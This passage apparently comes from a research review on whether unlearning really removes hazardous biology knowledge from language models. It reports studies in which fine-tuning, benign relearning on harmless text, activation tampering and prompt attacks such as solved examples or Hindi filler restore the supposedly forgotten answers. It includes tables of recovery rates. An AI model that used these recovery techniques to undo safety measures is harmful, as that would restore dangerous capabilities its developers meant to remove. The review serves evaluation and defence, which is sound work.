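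To check that the retraining wasn't supplying answers, Deeb and Roger used random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen these birthdays was trained on some of them and then scored at most 31.2% on the rest. This control doesn't fully cover the WMDP questions, where hundreds of solved examples could teach a model to favour the longest option. The results for historical years don't have that weakness, because every option is a year.

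Retraining can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it forget them. After GradDiff or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is hardly better than a model that never learned the birthdays would do. They suspect fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found something similar in models that handle both images and text. Their fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster under unlearning than their knowledge from pretraining. The experiments on forgetting across languages mostly used newly taught facts, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

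As a hard test case, Deeb and Roger also taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The facts had to remain in the untouched early layers, but accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. They warn that retraining might still fail against a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network.

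### Which text brings the answers back

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how closely training text has to relate to forgotten material to bring it back. They call the return of such material after training on harmless text *benign relearning*. For 15 WMDP questions, they found public articles on the general subject, had a GPT model turn these into background paragraphs, and checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. They trained the unlearned models on these paragraphs, then had them answer 70 hazard questions without multiple-choice options. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

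The average grade after gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2 with this training. In a variant that changed only a small set of added weights in Zephyr-7B, the original model scored 5.92, the NPO version 1.00, and the same version after relearning 5.08. The grades measured the quality and relevance of an answer, so part of the rise may just be from the models writing readably again. For RMU, multiple-choice answers came back easily, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences correctly.

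A small experiment suggests why training on related text can bring back unlearned answers. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony", and the model began to write "Mark" again, though that name never appeared in the passages. Unlearning had made both names unlikely but had left the link between them in place. The pair returned in every test after 17 steps when it had occurred seven times in each original list, but never returned when it had occurred only once.

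In the same setting, gibberish brought the pair back in only 9% of tests and lists of women's names in 20%. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences used for retraining matters more than their topic. They noticed that an earlier comparison had given the more relevant texts more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, meaningless filler text restored Harry Potter answers about as well as text about Harry Potter did. They reported the best score from each training run, which favours chance highs, but they did so for every kind of text.

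Yoon and colleagues ran their clearest test on TOFU's fictional authors. They took a model that had forgotten ten authors' full names and trained it either on other questions about those authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for different authors' full names. Training on the full-name questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. At one stage of gradient ascent, training on the other questions brought back none. Rewriting the material in many sentence forms before unlearning made it harder to bring back, which supports the suspicion that unlearning is often tied to the form of its training text.

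A failure to recover may therefore only mean that the tester picked the wrong text.

### How much the prompts missed

Che and colleagues compared prompts with *model tampering*, which means changing a model's weights or its activations. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned with eight methods. The tampering included removing some weights, disturbing the activations, and fine-tuning on biology papers or Wikipedia text. The table shows the best version for each method, with biology scores from the WMDP questions.

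| Method | Biology, standard | Biology, best prompt attack | Biology, best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
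| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Prompts recovered almost nothing from RR, as in Jang and colleagues' rewording tests. Prompts recovered 6% and tampering recovered 89%, measured against the original model under the same kind of attack. Recovery under tampering stayed low only for TAR, which could barely hold a conversation.

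None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Some of the training text was about biology, but such a small amount is very unlikely to have contained the answers to hundreds of questions.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Members of the team from the UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that they had kept secret from the others, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Tampering therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might reach, though the exceptions mean it isn't a strict upper bound. The estimate is useful because prompt attacks can miss a lot. The best of Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks got ELM to 38%, while Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler got a Llama model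 with ELM to 54.7%. Someone relying on the five attacks would have badly underestimated what a prompt could do, but the tampering score of 71% was higher than both results.

### Models that never learned the material

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data show how a model behaves when it lacks the knowledge. The team trained these 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

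O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions in front of the test question and, in a separate test, used a string found by automated search. The filtered models resisted both well on questions without answer options. On multiple-choice questions, the solved examples worked better on the filtered models than on models with circuit breaking (RR). A direct attack on the activations also raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

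The difference was clearest after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the hazardous papers themselves for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the unlearned models withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models the missing material in the prompt. They used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, each with a question that a non-expert could answer only by reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking still did badly. This check is useful because it needs only a prompt. A model that merely lacks a fact should be able to read it and use it, so failure suggests that the topic triggers a disruption. Success is less informative, since a model might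 suppress what it remembers and still read normally.

Missing knowledge therefore looks quite different from the effects of RMU or RR. When the knowledge is missing, unrelated training doesn't help, training on the topic helps slowly, and the model can use the facts as soon as someone supplies them. A higher multiple-choice score doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was there all along. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on deliberately false biology, scores often rose even though there were no true answers to learn. They suspect that the text sounded enough like biology to help the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

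Other teams also found that unlearned models regain a removed subject faster than filtered ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering withstood fine-tuning about ten times better than unlearning did. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU returned to the unfiltered model's level of text prediction within 50 steps of training on the removed subject, while a strictly filtered model needed 350.

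Speed is hard to interpret across studies, however. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical documents, then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel, while the filtered model in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed 92 million. But Glarou and Jaggi looked for the fastest training settings, and the models and subjects also differed. Predicting medical prose is also easier than knowing medicine, because a model can pick up the style and vocabulary quickly.

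Slow learning doesn't prove ignorance either. Glarou and Jaggi's method adds a step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to learn the subject, over 20 times as many as the filtered model, although it had seen medical text that the filtered model had not. The method makes a subject harder to learn, but doesn't necessarily leave less of it in the weights. Training on unrelated text avoids this problem because that text contains nothing about the subject.

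### Forgetting or breakdown?

Every prompt may also fail because the model no longer works properly. Diamant and colleagues tested for this with 100 safe questions on biology close to the hazardous topics. GPT-5.2 wrote four questions for each of 25 categories, and other models checked them. No human biologist checked them, though a human expert approved the matching set on cybersecurity. The original models got nearly all the biology questions right, so these questions are probably easier than the hazard questions. The last column shows the score after the model is given solved examples from the same safe set.

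| Model | MMLU | School and college biology | Nearby safe questions | The same, after solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, RMU | 40% | 38% | 26% | 25% |
| Llama, ELM | 54% | 66% | 48% | 46% |
| Zephyr, original | 59% | 72% | 98% | 99% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 58% | 69% | 47% | 25% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 53% | 46% | 28% | 93% |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on MMLU and three on school and college biology, but by 51 points on the nearby safe questions, so the usual exams showed almost none of that damage. RMU resisted attacks best on Llama, but there the model did no better than guessing on the nearby questions and lost about half of its score in ordinary biology.

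The Llama result seems more likely to reflect a breakdown of the model than the robust erasure Diamant and colleagues describe. If the model can't answer safe questions about related biology, a prompt can hardly get it to answer expert questions about dangerous viruses. Its score of exactly 25% after solved examples also looks like the single-letter answering seen under attack, which every method except ELM led to on both models.

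Some loss on related topics is normal even when a model really lacks the knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, filtering medicine out of the training data also made models worse at the biology questions in MMLU, though much less than at the medical ones. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave less coherent answers to medical questions but not to ordinary requests. Testing O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on the 100 safe questions would show how large a loss to expect from ignorance alone.

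When a model seems to have lost safe knowledge after unlearning, that knowledge may only be suppressed. Zephyr unlearned with ELM scored 28% on the nearby questions, but 93% when the prompt included solved examples. A tester who saw only the 28% would have concluded that unlearning had destroyed this knowledge.

Even severe damage to a model doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the material to forget and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the material to keep. They report that jailbreaks and solved examples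 fail on models in this state, but a short round of fine-tuning brought the two figures back to 80.0% and 65.0%.

That fine-tuning used the forgotten material itself, so it could have retaught the model some of that material. But the other material came back as well, which suggests that most of the model's knowledge had survived the collapse that made the model useless. When Xu and colleagues used a learning rate six times as high, the damage was permanent. Accuracy on the forgotten material was 0.0% after unlearning and only 2.1% after retraining, and the material the model was meant to keep did not return either.

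Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like lasting, targeted forgetting, using a method that changes only selected weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the material meant to be kept also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%, but did not collapse. They call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible. They did not retrain this model on any of the forgotten material, although retraining on a tenth of such material restored performance in their main experiments.

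### When users can only send prompts

Defenders of unlearning can reply that these checks set too high a standard. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't fine-tune it or edit its activations. If no prompt draws out the hazardous knowledge, it makes little difference to that person whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger accept this, writing that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) relies on the same argument. After its unlearned model was fine-tuned on only 400 ordinary instructions, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, and the paper recommends the method for models that nobody will train further.

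The reply is sound for a hosted model if the company keeps the weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune them. But some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Hu and colleagues point out that benign relearning could work through such a service. Their training texts are harmless articles, which a check for dangerous training data might let through. A company can also filter prompts as a second defence in case the unlearning fails.

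It is harder to show that no prompt works, because a test covers only the prompts that someone thought of, and users will think of others. Tampering is therefore worth testing even when only the developer can tamper with the model. Che and colleagues found that some of the milder tampering attacks, such as removing weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, also helped to predict how well prompt attacks would do. A hosted model that withstands only the prompts tested may still be safe, but its developer is relying on attackers not finding something like the Hindi filler. Withstanding tampering as well gives the model a safety margin.

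A model that never learned the hazardous material can still use it if a search tool puts it in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with abstracts showed. They note that a person with the same search tool could find the material without the model, so the model's extra help may be limited. This ability to use retrieved material can even be an advantage in a hosted model, because the company could give only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology.

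That reply fails for models with downloadable weights, because anyone with modest computing resources can run the 16 steps of fine-tuning that undid most of the methods in Che and colleagues' study. Refusal training is no safer. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models and found that tampering could make every one of them highly harmful while keeping it useful. Data filtering does much better, but O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They think an attacker may find it harder to collect good training text on a truly dangerous subject, and they leave open how much text the attacker would need. Even their best combination of filtering and circuit breaking failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant abstract in the prompt.
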